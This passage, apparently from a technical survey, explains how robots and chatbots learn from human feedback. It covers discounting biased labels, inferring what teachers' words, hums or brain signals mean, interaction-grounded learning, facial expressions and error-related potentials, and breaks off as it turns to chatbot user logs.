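β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that is 90% likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.02, while one that is 10% likely to be biased gets about 0.98. D depends on the person's answer as well as the question, so a correct answer to the Linda problem still counts almost fully.

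They tested this on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases, with labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. Language models trained with the variable β preferred the unbiased answer more often than those trained without it, and did not get worse at unrelated tasks. However, the researchers created the biased labels themselves and chose k and θ using questions with known correct answers. The method is a way to discount mistakes that a second judge can recognise, but it helps less when people disagree about what they want and there is no correct answer to check against.

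Another approach is to model how the errors arise. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats seemingly irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. A person who takes a wrong turn may know where she wants to go and choose sensibly given what she remembers. The algorithm infers from her actions how her memory works and what she currently believes, so it doesn't have to treat the wrong turn as a preference or as random noise. The algorithm needs to know how the environment works, and the paper describes its model of memory as probably too simple for real people.

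## Fourth view: the agent should learn what the signal means

In the examples so far, the robot usually knew from the start that "+" meant approval. Somebody had to program that meaning. Najar and Chetouani see two drawbacks: most people cannot program the signals for a new task themselves, and they have to teach with signals the designer chose instead of their own words and gestures.

With some signals, the designer doesn't know the meaning either. A brain–computer interface lets a person control a device through recordings of her brain activity, but these recordings differ between people and change over time. So she usually starts with a calibration phase, in which she watches events that the experimenter has labelled while a program learns to tell her reactions apart. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) puts the length of this phase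 at 30 to 40 minutes for the signals the brain produces when someone judges an action right or wrong. She could skip calibration if the device learned what her signals meant while working on her task.

The robot needs to understand the signals to learn the task, but it needs to know the task to work out what the signals mean. The I-SABL algorithm could learn what a dog trainer's silence meant because it started with the meanings of praise and punishment. A robot that isn't given the meaning of any signal needs some other information to start from.

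### Starting from labels, tasks or rewards

An agent can learn what signals mean from labelled examples collected before teaching begins. Najar and Chetouani describe a 2007 system by Kim and Scassellati that learned to sort tones of voice into two classes, then turned each new utterance into a numerical reward. EMPATHIC, a system that learns from facial expressions, also starts from people's reactions to known events. This approach lets teachers behave more naturally, but it still requires a calibration phase.

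The robot can also start from a list of possible tasks and check which one explains the signals. This method needs no labelled signals, but someone has to write the list.

A third option is to learn what a signal means from reward. Najar applied this to instructions such as gestures, by giving each signal i a policy of its own, where π(i, a) is the probability that the signal means action a. One method averages what the robot has learned to do in the states where it has seen the signal:

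π(i, a) = Σ π(s, a) P(s | i).

The sum runs over the states s, and P(s | i) is the probability that the robot was in state s when it saw the signal. Suppose the robot in the row of cells has learned to move right with probability 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.7 in cell 3, and the person has made the same wave equally often in both. The wave then means "right" with probability 0.8. The robot can use this meaning immediately if she waves when it is in cell 1, where it has little experience.

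Najar also tried updating the signal's meaning at every step. If a reward makes moving right more likely in cell 2, the same change makes the robot more likely to interpret the wave as "right". Of the methods Najar compared, this one offered the best compromise between performance and the amount of computation. All of these methods need either a programmed reward function or evaluative feedback, such as "+", that the robot already understands.

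### "Dax" and "wug"

Suppose the robot knows that the goal is at one end of the row, in cell 1 or cell 4. It also knows that one of the words "dax" and "wug" means "correct" and the other means "wrong", but not which is which. The person says "dax" after every move to the right and "wug" after every move to the left.

If the goal is cell 4, moving right is correct, so "dax" means "correct". If the goal is cell 1, moving right is wrong, so "dax" means "wrong". Both explanations fit everything the person has said and would fit equally well after a thousand more moves.

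The robot then tries to move up, into the wall along the row. This wastes a step wherever the goal is, so the person's response must mean "wrong". She says "wug", so "dax" means "correct" and the goal is cell 4.

The same reasoning works if she makes mistakes. Suppose she uses the wrong word 10% of the time. Consistent answers to left and right moves leave the probability that the goal is cell 4 at 50%. If she then says "wug" after a bump, the probability rises to about 90%, and a second "wug" after a bump raises it to almost 99%.

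A robot that already understood both words would learn nothing from bumping into the wall, because it would expect the same answer under either task. A robot that is unsure of the words therefore has to explore differently, sometimes taking actions that by themselves reveal nothing about the task.

The bump resolves the ambiguity only if both words judge the agent's moves as good or bad. If "dax" meant moving right and "wug" meant any other move, the person would have said the same words wherever the goal was.

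### Finding the task that sorts the signals best

Real signals are rarely as easy to tell apart as two words. Grizou and colleagues represent each signal as a list of measurements, such as the features of a sound or a brain recording. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. It starts with a list of candidate tasks, which must include the person's, and computes the best policy for each.
2. It assumes that one candidate is the true task and labels every past signal to match. A signal counts as "correct" if the action before it followed that task's best policy, and as "wrong" otherwise, with an allowance for human error.
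3. It sets one signal aside, trains a classifier on the others using these labels, and checks how well the classifier predicts the missing signal. It repeats this for every signal and multiplies the results to get a score for the task.
4. It scores all the other candidates in the same way. Once one task's score is more than nine times that of its closest rival, it accepts that task and carries it out.
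5. It keeps the labels from the accepted task, so it starts the next task with a better idea of what the signals mean.

Suppose the person in the row-of-cells example hums instead of speaking. She hums at about 200 hertz when the robot moves right, and at about 150 hertz when it moves left or bumps into the wall. If the goal is cell 4, the high notes are labeled "correct" and the low notes "wrong". If the goal is cell 1, the high notes are labeled "wrong", but the low notes are labeled "correct" after left moves and "wrong" after bumps. A classifier trained on the labels for cell 1 is bad at predicting the labels of notes left out of training, so cell 4 gets the higher score.

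When choosing what to try next, the algorithm favours actions whose expected signal differs most across the plausible tasks. Grizou and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped world whose goal is at one end of the crossbar. Moving along the crossbar produces the same tie as "dax" and "wug". Moving up and down the stem reveals which signals mean "correct", because the same stem moves are correct for both tasks, but it doesn't reveal the goal. The agent needs both kinds of move. In most worlds no single action has an unambiguous meaning, so the agent has to combine evidence from many actions.

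The first demonstration, according to Grizou's project page, was a pick-and-place robot that had to identify the arrangement of cubes a user had in mind. Najar and Chetouani describe a 2013 system by Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer that worked with speech. The robot knew the possible tasks and could plan for each, and it learned what the person's words meant while it inferred which task she wanted. The words could be evaluations or instructions about what to do next. An earlier system needed some signals with known meanings to get started.

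### Tests with brain signals

Grizou and colleagues tested the 2014 algorithm in a grid of 25 cells, any of which could be the goal. With simulated signals, success depended mainly on how easy the two kinds of signal were to tell apart. The agent completed over 30 tasks on average in 500 steps when a classifier trained on labelled examples could distinguish them more than 90% of the time, but it could not identify even one task when the classifier's accuracy was below 60%. An agent that always headed for the most likely goal rarely gathered enough evidence to be confident of it.

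They then used brain recordings from an earlier experiment, in which people had watched a device move and mentally judged each movement. The algorithm always identified the first task correctly. For comparison, they calibrated classifiers on 200, 300 or 400 labelled examples and then left them unchanged. These got the first task right between 23% and 76% of the time, depending on the quality of the recordings and the length of calibration. In one run with signals of 80% quality, the self-calibrating agent had identified two tasks by step 134, while the longest calibration would have lasted until step 400.

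The comparison is somewhat unfair to calibration, because a calibrated system could keep learning too. Recordings also can't react to the agent, whereas a person may change how she signals if she thinks the robot has misunderstood her.

*Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) tested the approach live with eight people. Each watched a cursor on a grid of 25 squares and judged whether each action was right for a target that the program didn't know. The cursor acted every 3 to 3.5 seconds, and 500 actions took about 50 minutes. The participants had usable control from the start, without calibration. They reached the intended goal sooner than with a standard calibration, and reached more goals in the same time. This comparison relies partly on simulations and on earlier sessions with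 three of the same people, so the evidence is less direct than a trial that assigned people to one method or the other.

The program in this experiment had two ways of avoiding the "dax" and "wug" problem. First, the cursor could announce that it had reached the target. In any given square, that announcement is wrong under 24 of the 25 possible tasks, and it works much like the bump into the wall. Second, the researchers knew that brain signals after errors are stronger on average than those after correct actions, so the program gave a higher score to tasks under which the "wrong" signals were stronger. The designers had therefore still fixed a small part of the meaning, as if they had known in advance that people say "wrong" more loudly than "correct".

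Learning what the words mean also leaves other questions about interpretation open. The algorithm labels past signals by assuming that the person compares each action with the best policy for her task. If she praises a mediocre action because it is an improvement, as people tended to do in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment, the algorithm mislabels the signal even when it assumes the right task.

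It is also unclear whether people would prefer to choose their own signals, or would teach better if they could. Grizou and colleagues leave both questions open, and point out that users are normally told how to operate a machine. A fixed meaning may be more convenient for someone who can easily learn two buttons. The argument for having the agent learn the meaning is stronger for brain signals, which a person can't simply adjust to suit the machine.

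### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) does not require a list of tasks. In each round, the agent observes a situation, takes one of K actions, and receives feedback, such as a sound, a gesture or a brain signal. The feedback depends on a reward that the agent never sees, which is 1 if the action succeeded and 0 if it failed. An action has no effect on later situations.

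No algorithm can solve this problem without further assumptions, and Xie and colleagues make three. First, the feedback contains information about the hidden reward. Second, for a given reward, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action, so a person who is pleased reacts the same way whatever pleased her. Third, random actions usually fail.

The agent looks for a policy and, at the same time, a decoder that estimates the hidden reward from each piece of feedback as a number between 0 and 1. It maximises the difference between the decoded reward of its policy and that of random actions. If it maximised the decoded reward alone, a decoder that decodes all feedback as success would always get the top score, whereas the difference gives that decoder a score of zero.

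Let p be the true success rate of the policy and p₀ the success rate of random actions. Let D be the decoder's average output after successes minus its average output after failures. The second assumption makes D the same for every policy, and the score becomes

score = (p − p₀) × D.

A perfect policy with a perfect decoder has p = 1 and D = 1, so it scores 1 − p₀. But the product is also positive when both factors are negative. A policy that always fails, with a decoder that labels every failure a success, has p = 0 and D = −1, so it scores p₀. The agent can tell the two solutions apart only if 1 − p₀ is larger than p₀, so random actions must fail more than half the time.

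| Actions available, one of them correct | Random success rate | Score of the right solution | Score of the reversed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, right, and up or down into a wall | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ten possible answers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If we treat each move in the row of cells as a separate round, the first line shows the tie between "dax" and "wug". In the second line, the two useless moves break the tie, as the single bump did before. The agent only needs to know that most moves are wrong, not which moves are useless.

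Xie and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy in this way. Their online algorithm, E2G, takes random actions until it has enough data to rule out the reversed solution, then alternates between exploring and using what it has learned. Over T rounds, its total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly as T^(2/3). Its average loss per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

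They tested the idea on handwritten digits. The agent saw a picture of a digit and guessed which digit it was. It then saw a picture of a handwritten 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong, but nobody told it what these pictures meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it identified 82.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for an agent that was told whether each guess was right and 90.6% for one that was told the correct digit.

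In this test, the agent could have sorted the feedback pictures into two groups first and worked out their meaning afterwards, but Xie and colleagues show that this doesn't work in general. For example, the test could have ten versions. In version 7, a correct guess produces a picture of a 7 and a wrong guess produces any other digit at random, and the other versions follow the same pattern. Random guesses are right one time in ten, so each digit makes up a tenth of the feedback in every version. An agent therefore can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means success. It has to consider which situations and actions led to each picture, as interaction-grounded learning does.

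### Relaxing the assumptions

The second assumption is the most restrictive. Xie and colleagues think it is reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has her own words for approval, but not for brain signals, which also reflect other things. Three later papers weaken the assumption, but each requires the agent to know something else instead.

| Paper | Besides the hidden reward, feedback may depend on | Guarantee | What the agent must know |
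|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nothing | Average loss shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3) | Random actions usually fail |
| 2022 | The action | A nearly optimal policy, given enough data | For each action, a way of choosing it that is usually wrong, or one that is usually right |
| 2024 | The situation, including who the user is | Average loss shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3) | Limits on how often actions succeed in each situation |
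| 2026 | The situation and the final state | Average loss shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), with a suitable prediction method | Similar limits, and the value of final states where every action is equally good |

The last three also assume that the agent's set of possible decoders includes a perfect one.

**Feedback that contains the action.** Suppose a person thinks of a number, a computer displays its guess, and a scanner records her brain's response. The recording reflects the number she sees as well as her judgement of it. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, show how this defeats the earlier method. Let the numbers run from 1 to 10, and let the feedback be the displayed number if the guess is wrong and the next number up if it is right (after 10 comes 1). A perfect policy then produces every feedback value equally often, just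 as random guessing does, so it scores zero with any decoder. A policy that always displays 1, with a decoder that treats a feedback of 1 as success, scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. (The paper gives 0.9 for a decoder that treats 2 as success, but by its own definitions that decoder scores 0.)

The new algorithm, AI-IGL, considers each action separately. For the display "7", it looks for a way to split the feedback into two groups that it can predict from the situation, which here is the person's brain activity while she was imagining her number. This separates successes from failures but doesn't show which group is which, so the agent uses background knowledge to decide. If it knows that a random display of "7" is usually wrong, but the decoder labels most of these displays as successes, it swaps the decoder's labels.

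This does not help in the row of cells. If the goal is cell 4, moving right is correct in every cell, so there are no failures to separate from the successes. The method suits tasks in which each action is sometimes correct but usually wrong.

On 271 classification datasets where the feedback consisted of the action and the hidden reward, AI-IGL averaged 35.7% accuracy. The 2021 method averaged 15.7%, and an agent that saw the reward directly averaged 58.0%. Always giving the same answer achieved 25.3%, which was better than the 2021 method. On the 83 largest datasets, AI-IGL reached 50.1%, compared with 58.4% for the agent that saw the reward. In a simulation of the number-guessing task with three digits, AI-IGL was right 89.1% of the time with 1% noise and 64.3% with 10% noise, while the 2021 method stayed at chance. The simulator was based on real brain scans, but nobody used the system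 live.

The same feedback can mean different things from different users. One person may say "hm" when she is pleased and another when she is annoyed. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that feedback can depend on the user, the situation and the reward, and that the action affects it only through the reward. The agent first acts at random, then learns to guess from the feedback which action it took.

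Suppose a user can receive five answers, only one of which is good. If her reaction means she is pleased, the agent must have given the good answer, which has probability 1. If she is displeased, each of the four bad answers has probability 1/4. So a reaction that identifies the action signals success, whatever words the user chose. If four of the five answers were good, displeasure would identify the action instead, and the agent would mistake it for approval. The method therefore requires successful actions to be in the minority in every situation.

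The agent has to estimate these probabilities. If it counted only a probability of 1 as success, a small error that lowered the estimate to 0.95 would turn a success into a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the estimated reward rise gradually with the probability. In this example, it rises from 0 at a probability of 0.625 to 1 at a probability of 1, so a probability of 0.95 gives a reward of about 0.87. When the probabilities are exact, the estimated reward never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action.

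They tested this on handwritten digits too, but a correct guess produced the next digit and a wrong guess the previous one. A picture of a 4 therefore meant success if the original digit was a 3 and failure if it was a 5. Their better algorithm identified 90.3% of new digits correctly, compared with 89.4% when it used a sharp cut-off. That difference is well within the variation between its four runs, so the case for the gradual version is mainly theoretical. In a second test, the agent chose among five answers to a question and learned from written reactions. A language model wrote these reactions and was told to sound satisfied or dissatisfied, so they were probably more consistent than those of real users.

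**Tasks with several steps.** *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks where feedback comes only at the end, as when a chatbot asks a clarifying question before it makes a booking. The agent first learns how to reach each possible final state. It ignores those it can hardly ever reach, because they don't matter much. In the others, it acts at random and learns to guess its last action from the feedback, as before. It then uses the decoded rewards to learn a policy for the whole task.

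When an interaction has several steps, a new problem is that all actions may be equally good or bad in some final states, for example when a chatbot has nothing useful left to say. The agent then can't learn anything about the last action from the feedback, or work out whether the user is pleased. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the designer to specify the value of such states, for example 0 for a chatbot that can only answer "I don't know", so that the agent can decide whether to avoid them. The proof also assumes that the hidden reward depends only on the situation, the final state and the last action, and that actions have the same effects for every user.

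In a simulated three-step task, the feedback matched the hidden reward in one type of situation and was its opposite in another. After 40,000 episodes, the average reward was close to 0.7, compared with 0.729 for the best policy. In a test with about 3,700 restaurant and cinema booking dialogues, the agent chose a clarifying question and then a booking, and its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong options, which lacked details or contained false information, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would handle a real booking system's mistakes.

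## Facial expressions and brain signals that were not meant to teach

People raise their eyebrows at cruise control and scold automatic doors without meaning to teach them anything. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent could learn from such reactions without any extra effort from the person. They expect these reactions to be less informative and harder to interpret than deliberate signals.

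Suppose the person watching the robot in the row of cells smiles as it steps left. A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and the robot should respond differently to each. She may be smiling at an earlier move, since reactions come late, or at the next one, since people also react to what they expect. TAMER's delay rule for button presses doesn't cover anticipation, because it credits only past moves. She may also be smiling at a message on her phone. A robot with a camera therefore has to decide first whether a smile concerns its behaviour at all, which a robot with a button can usually assume about a press.

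### Three ways to interpret a face

The simplest interpretation gives each emotion a fixed reward, such as +1 for a happy face and −1 for a sad one. DQN-TAMER did this, using an existing program to recognise the emotion. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier robot, built by Broekens, that added rewards of this kind to the task's own reward. The robot learned faster than one without the added rewards, but the system relied on nine stickers on the person's face.

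Such a table can easily be wrong. When Cui and colleagues recorded people watching a simulated taxi, smiles were common but did not reliably go with good or bad events. A robot that counted every smile as +1 would have learned mostly from noise. Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods tended to follow good ones.

A designer can avoid writing the table by using people's button presses as labels for their faces. *Facial Feedback* reports a test of this with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, of whom 498 provided usable data. The visitors spent up to 15 minutes training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario, with one key for reward and one for punishment, while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers then trained a neural network to tell which key a person had pressed from video of the second before and the second after the press.

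They told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, although only the keys did. Some visitors saw a leaderboard that compared their agent with those of their family or friends. The table shows how often the network correctly identified the key for people whose faces it had not seen in training. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Condition | Reward key | Punishment key | Overall |
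|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told that faces count | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% |

The researchers replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each key press with the network's prediction from the person's face, so nobody trained an agent live with facial expressions alone. In the first three conditions, the agent did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for an agent that always received the correct sign. The replay was also easier than live training because the network only had to interpret faces at moments when people had pressed a key, while a live system would have to find those moments itself.

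The third interpretation treats the face as a prediction of future reward. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) tested this on a simulated task in which an agent chooses a grip for an object and then moves towards it. If the user dislikes the agent's behaviour, she presses a button, which gives a reward of −5 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent tracks 23 points on her eyebrows and mouth, and learns how much reward tends to follow each expression. If she presses the button once after half of her frowns and never after a smile, a frown has a value of −2.5 and a smile has a value of 0. The method would work just as well for someone who smiled when annoyed, because the agent learns what each expression means from the reward that follows it.

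Over 15 rounds, each with a new object, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times with face valuing and 623.6 times without it. The face-valuing agent had learned to keep switching grips until it saw a "go ahead" expression. It had not learned which grip suited which object, so it would always need to see the user's face. The comparison also favoured face valuing, because the other agent identified objects only by number and could not apply its experience to new ones. With only two grips to choose from, that agent did better. All the results come from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to make clear, repeatable expressions, so her face was an explicit signal.

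### EMPATHIC: paying people to want the same thing

Cui and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from people who were not trying to teach. Labeling these people's reactions requires knowing what they want, so the researchers paid them according to how much the agent earned. In their method, EMPATHIC, a program first learns to map reactions to a known reward, and an agent then uses this map to learn a task from reactions alone.

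Seventeen people with an average age of 20, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi on a grid of 64 squares. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each person started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card. Cui and colleagues told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The taxi did not learn, but picked one of the three kinds of object at random and drove towards it. It sometimes changed course on the way, which the researchers hoped would provoke stronger reactions.

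Before relying on a program, the six authors tested whether they could read these faces themselves. Each watched one recording of every observer, next to a version of the game in which coloured squares hid what the objects were, and then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. They measured success with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average.

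The six authors' average score was 0.209, meaning they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Five of the six scored above chance, but only the best, with 0.569 (about 78% of pairs), did significantly better than guessing after a correction for testing six people. The recordings therefore contain enough information to rank the objects, but most of the six could not reliably extract it.

Existing software measured head and facial muscle movements, and a trained neural network used them to estimate the probability that the person had just seen an event worth +6, −1 or −5. The network received no information about the game, so that designers could use it for other tasks. Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, but the version that worked best used only measurements from after the event.

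The agent combines these estimates with Bayes' rule. Suppose the taxi hits a purple object, and the network gives probabilities of 60% for +6, 25% for −1 and 15% for −5. If all six ways of assigning the rewards to the objects were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 60% chance that purple objects are passengers. A second reaction with the same estimates raises this to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225), or about 81%. Weak evidence from single reactions can add up, as long as the network does not make the same mistake every time.

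Cui and colleagues tested the model on one held-out session from each observer, and it ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). It still did so when trained without the extra labels that two of the researchers had made by marking gestures such as nods and eye-rolls (p = 0.0207). In a separate comparison, the model generally did badly on the observers whom the researchers had also found hard to read, which suggests that some people's faces revealed little. Reactions to roadblocks and parked cars looked much alike, so faces showed that something bad had happened more clearly than how bad it was.

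**Live learning.** Ten new people then each watched a taxi that updated its estimate of the reward function from their facial expressions and changed its behaviour during the session. The taxi earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up assigning the highest probability to a reward function that leads to the best behaviour, though with high confidence in only three. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited unpaid friends and tested them at home. These participants had no money at stake and no practice at the game, which probably made the test harder. The results are encouraging evidence that the map works for new people, but the trial was small and informal.

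Fourteen of the original observers also watched a robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin. They earned $2 if it recycled a can and lost $1 if it recycled anything else. The arm had eight fixed routines, and each person saw seven of them. The researchers used a network trained only on the taxi recordings to score how positive each face looked, then averaged the scores over each routine and then over all observers. Ranking the routines by these averages gave an order that agreed well with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

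This shows that a map can carry over from one task to another, but the test conditions were favourable. The network had already learned from the same people's faces, and the result pools the whole group's reactions, while a household robot might have only one or two people to watch.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the faces, including action value, advantage and whether an action was optimal, but all of these attempts failed on new data. They suspect that these labels changed from one moment to the next while the face stayed almost the same. Rewards in the taxi game were rare and easy to see, so they were easier to match with reactions. The successful prediction of reward is therefore weak evidence that faces express reward rather than, say, advantage. A map from single moments to rewards also leaves out the history of an interaction, and *REACT* (2024), a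 pair of datasets on reactions to robots, offers preliminary evidence that this history matters for interpreting a reaction.

### Brain signals that follow a perceived error

When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after a person's own error in a choice task, followed by a positive wave at 200 to 500 milliseconds. A similar response appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after people see feedback that something went wrong. The response is involuntary and has a narrower meaning than a smile.

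The brain's response to a robot's mistake is difficult to detect. In the 13 studies of human–robot collaboration that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, average accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%, and every study took place in a laboratory. In most of them, the robot made programmed mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. Suppose the robot makes a mistake in 20% of trials and the decoder is right 75% of the time, whether or not there was a mistake. When the decoder reports a mistake, the probability that the robot made one is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 43%. Mental workload and boredom both weaken the brain's response, so a busy or bored person may appear to approve.

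Timing is also less exact than the figures in milliseconds make it seem. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) points out that people do not always notice an error when it happens. The researchers therefore aligned their recordings with the button presses people used to report mistakes. An everyday system for reading unintended reactions would not have those button presses.

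*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used brain signals recorded in an earlier experiment from 12 people as they watched a robot. A decoder estimated the probability p that a signal showed a perceived error, and it was 70% to 90% accurate for most people. A simulated arm, which had to move an object past obstacles, received 1 − p in addition to the task's own reward. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54%, and an arm that learned only from success and collisions never succeeded.

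The 12 people had never seen the simulated arm, so their recordings can stand in for live reactions only if the program plays an "error" recording whenever the arm does something a person would object to. Somebody has to define which actions those are. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from a signal as noisy as a decoded brain response, but not that people watching this arm would have produced that signal.

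In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same recordings with a similar task, but changed the extra reward to 0.5 − p so that likely errors reduced the arm's reward. Success rose from 22% without brain signals to 37% when the extra reward was weighted at 0.3, and fell to 14% at 0.5. Kim, Shin and Lee had found the opposite pattern, with the best results at 0.7, the highest weight they tried. The two studies used different reward formulas, and success varied so widely within each condition that the best weight remains uncertain. Both formulas also reward the arm for every step that looks acceptable, so it could keep collecting reward by repeating steps instead of reaching the goal, which ends the task.

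For *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals*, Omer, Ferracuti and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG signals from ten people as they watched 200 short videos from the viewpoint of a simulated robotic wheelchair. The wheelchair hit an obstacle in a fifth of the videos. The researchers classified the signals afterwards, not in real time, despite the title. Accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 72.9% and averaged about 56%. They compared this with steering by looking at flickering squares, which was 68.7% to 84.9% accurate.

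Omer and colleagues report that the error signals nevertheless led to more successful obstacle avoidance for most participants, with success rates of 45% to 71%, compared with 32% to 61% for steering commands. But these rates follow almost exactly from the decoding accuracies. Avoiding an obstacle took either one correct error detection or three correct steering commands. The first participant's steering commands were decoded with an accuracy of 0.849, and 0.849³ is 0.61, the reported success rate for steering. The comparison shows the advantage of needing only one correct signal, but provides no separate evidence about how well the wheelchair would drive.

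Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, tested three uses of a slower signal, changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. Their recordings came from 21 people who had watched or steered a robot that picked up and placed a cube. Adding the decoded signal to a simulated robot's reward made it learn little or no faster. Using the signal to adjust the action values made it learn clearly faster, and using it to decide which past experiences the robot should study most gave a modest improvement. The gain from adjusting action values shrank when they added random errors to the decoder's output, so it probably came from the brain signal.

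This directly shows that the same reactions can be useful under one interpretation and almost useless under another, but not which interpretation matches what the people thought. Santaniello and colleagues labelled each brain signal according to whether the robot's action was close to optimal, and they acknowledge that the person watching may have judged the action differently.

Stronger evidence about how live users react comes from older, simpler experiments. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a robot that learned which action each of a person's gestures called for, using error signals from her brain as reward during the interaction. The better the decoder worked, the better the robot learned, with correlations of about 0.87 to 0.97. In another experiment, people guessed from a robot's gaze which of three objects it had chosen, and the robot adapted when it detected an error signal. Correct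 guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 trials, although the people were learning too. Along with the live cursor experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, these studies show that brain signals can guide learning during an interaction, at least when there are few options and the person is paying attention.

### New people, new places and other cultures

A network's accuracy on people it was trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on new people. Parreira, Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions*, showed 30 people in a laboratory and 29 people online 30 short videos, some in which a person or a robot failed at something and others in which nothing went wrong. When the researchers divided the video frames at random, so that the same people appeared in training and testing, a neural network recognised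 reactions to failure with about 99% accuracy. When they tested it on new people from the same group, accuracy fell to 48% online and 55% in the laboratory, which is close to guessing. Networks trained on one group and tested on the other were between 43% and 57% accurate, even those that had scored 99% on the random split.

Two frames taken a fifteenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the 99% may largely reflect memory of particular faces. The museum study did better with strangers, at 66% to 78%, but its network had the advantage of learning from hundreds of people instead of a few dozen. Each of its clips also showed someone actively judging the agent, whereas Parreira and colleagues labelled everything after a failure as a reaction, even if the person's face did not move.

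More recent work has had most success when detectors are tested on the same people they were trained on. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed faces from below with a camera worn around the neck, and report that their error detector generalised especially well to new data from the same people. Each participant first spent about five minutes copying facial movements, and the researchers had to exclude two people whose large earrings disturbed the image. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success when training and testing on the same people, but includes no test on new people. Results for brain signals are mixed. Kim, Shin and Lee tested their decoders on people left out of training, while Omer and colleagues found that theirs had to be tailored to each person.

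None of these experiments trained a model on people from one culture and tested it on people from another. The museum's visitors came from more than 27 countries, but accuracy was reported by experimental condition, not by country. In the study with laboratory and online groups, the groups differed in lighting and camera angle as well as culture, so the study can't show that culture caused the failure. Cui and colleagues warn that a map may work poorly for groups with few members in the training data, and suggest training it for particular users.

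### When people know that their faces count

In the museum study, visitors who were told that the agent was learning from their faces moved their mouths more, and the researchers concluded that they were exaggerating. This raised the network's accuracy by four or five percentage points. The leaderboard also made visitors' faces more expressive, even though they were not told to use them.

People's faces are therefore easier to read when they know about the camera, but this knowledge also turns an implicit signal into an explicit one. A person may now smile to encourage the agent, as she would press a button, and she has to keep making the effort. A map trained on people unaware of the camera could misread her, because her smile no longer depends only on what she feels about the last event. She could also mislead the agent on purpose, as in Cui and colleagues' example of someone using false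 reactions to make a hospital robot get in other people's way.

Keeping people unaware would preserve the original signal, but they could not consent. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages, infer their views on sensitive subjects and make the messages more persuasive.

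## What users' replies and ratings tell a chatbot

Users reply to a chatbot in words, which a language model can usually understand. Unlike an agent in interaction-grounded learning, it doesn't first have to learn what each signal means, but it still has to decide what to change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks whether water is wet and tells the chatbot to answer YES or NO. The chatbot writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

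The chatbot could take this reply as a bad mark for its last answer and make the whole answer less likely, including the correct word "YES". It could take the reply as a correction, meaning that the answer should have been only "YES". Or it could take the reply as evidence of a lasting preference, perhaps for short answers or only for having instructions followed exactly. These two preferences call for different behaviour when the same user asks an open question about tax law.

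### What the logs contain

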